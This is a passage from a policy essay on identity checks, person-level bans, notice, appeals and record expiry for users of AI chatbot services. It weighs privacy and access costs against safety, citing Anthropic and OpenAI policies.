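Identity checks create a risk for everyone who takes them, including the vast majority who will never misuse an AI service. If a face scan is stolen, its owner can't change their face the way they would change a password. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry among the data it may collect. Anthropic says it asks for as little information as possible and doesn't use that information to train models.

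Many people also have good reasons to use a chatbot without giving their name. Someone might ask about an abusive partner, an illness or a crime by their employer, but may not ask if a company can link the conversation to their passport. Governments may also demand such records, so Lantern's members have agreed not to accept signals from governments and to disclose any government request within 14 days, according to BSR. Anthropic says it may share identity data when a valid legal process requires it.

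Bans that follow the person could hurt researchers more than most users, because testing a model's safeguards can look like an attack. An independent researcher might lose a work account as well as a test account, and could reasonably decide that the research isn't worth the risk. Vetted access protects those who get it, but an individual can't apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI limits approval to particular projects and models. Anthropic pays outsiders to find certain weaknesses and accepts reports of successful attacks on its safeguards, but that helps only researchers whose work fits its terms. It is not known how much research people have abandoned.

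These objections apply more strongly to checking everybody than to checking only people who want unusually dangerous capabilities. If a service with 100 million users required identification and 1% of them had no acceptable document (Anthropic, for example, doesn't accept digital IDs or temporary paper IDs), a million people would lose access. At the same rate, checking 10,000 people who want help with advanced hacking would exclude 100 of them.

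### Notice, appeal and expiry

People can't challenge a sanction they don't know about. A provider that closes an account because it resembles a banned one should therefore tell the owner why. Notice may also improve behaviour, as the Facebook study of deletions and warnings suggests. The exception is a police investigation, where notice could alert a dangerous person.

Appeals matter even more when a sanction covers several accounts, because the owner of one of them may have done nothing wrong. The successful appeals against Anthropic's bans show that mistakes are common enough to need a remedy. Identity records can help someone mistaken for a banned user prove that they are a different person.

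Old records should also expire, at least for minor violations. If old behaviour predicts future behaviour as poorly on AI services as it did on CNN, Breitbart and IGN, deleting a provider's old records would make its predictions only slightly less accurate. Records of serious threats should last longer, because a rule that erased every record after six months would have erased the Tumbler Ridge shooter's before the attack. A provider could delete a record of a few refused requests after several months and keep a record of planned violence for years, as long as a person has confirmed the violation and the user can still appeal.
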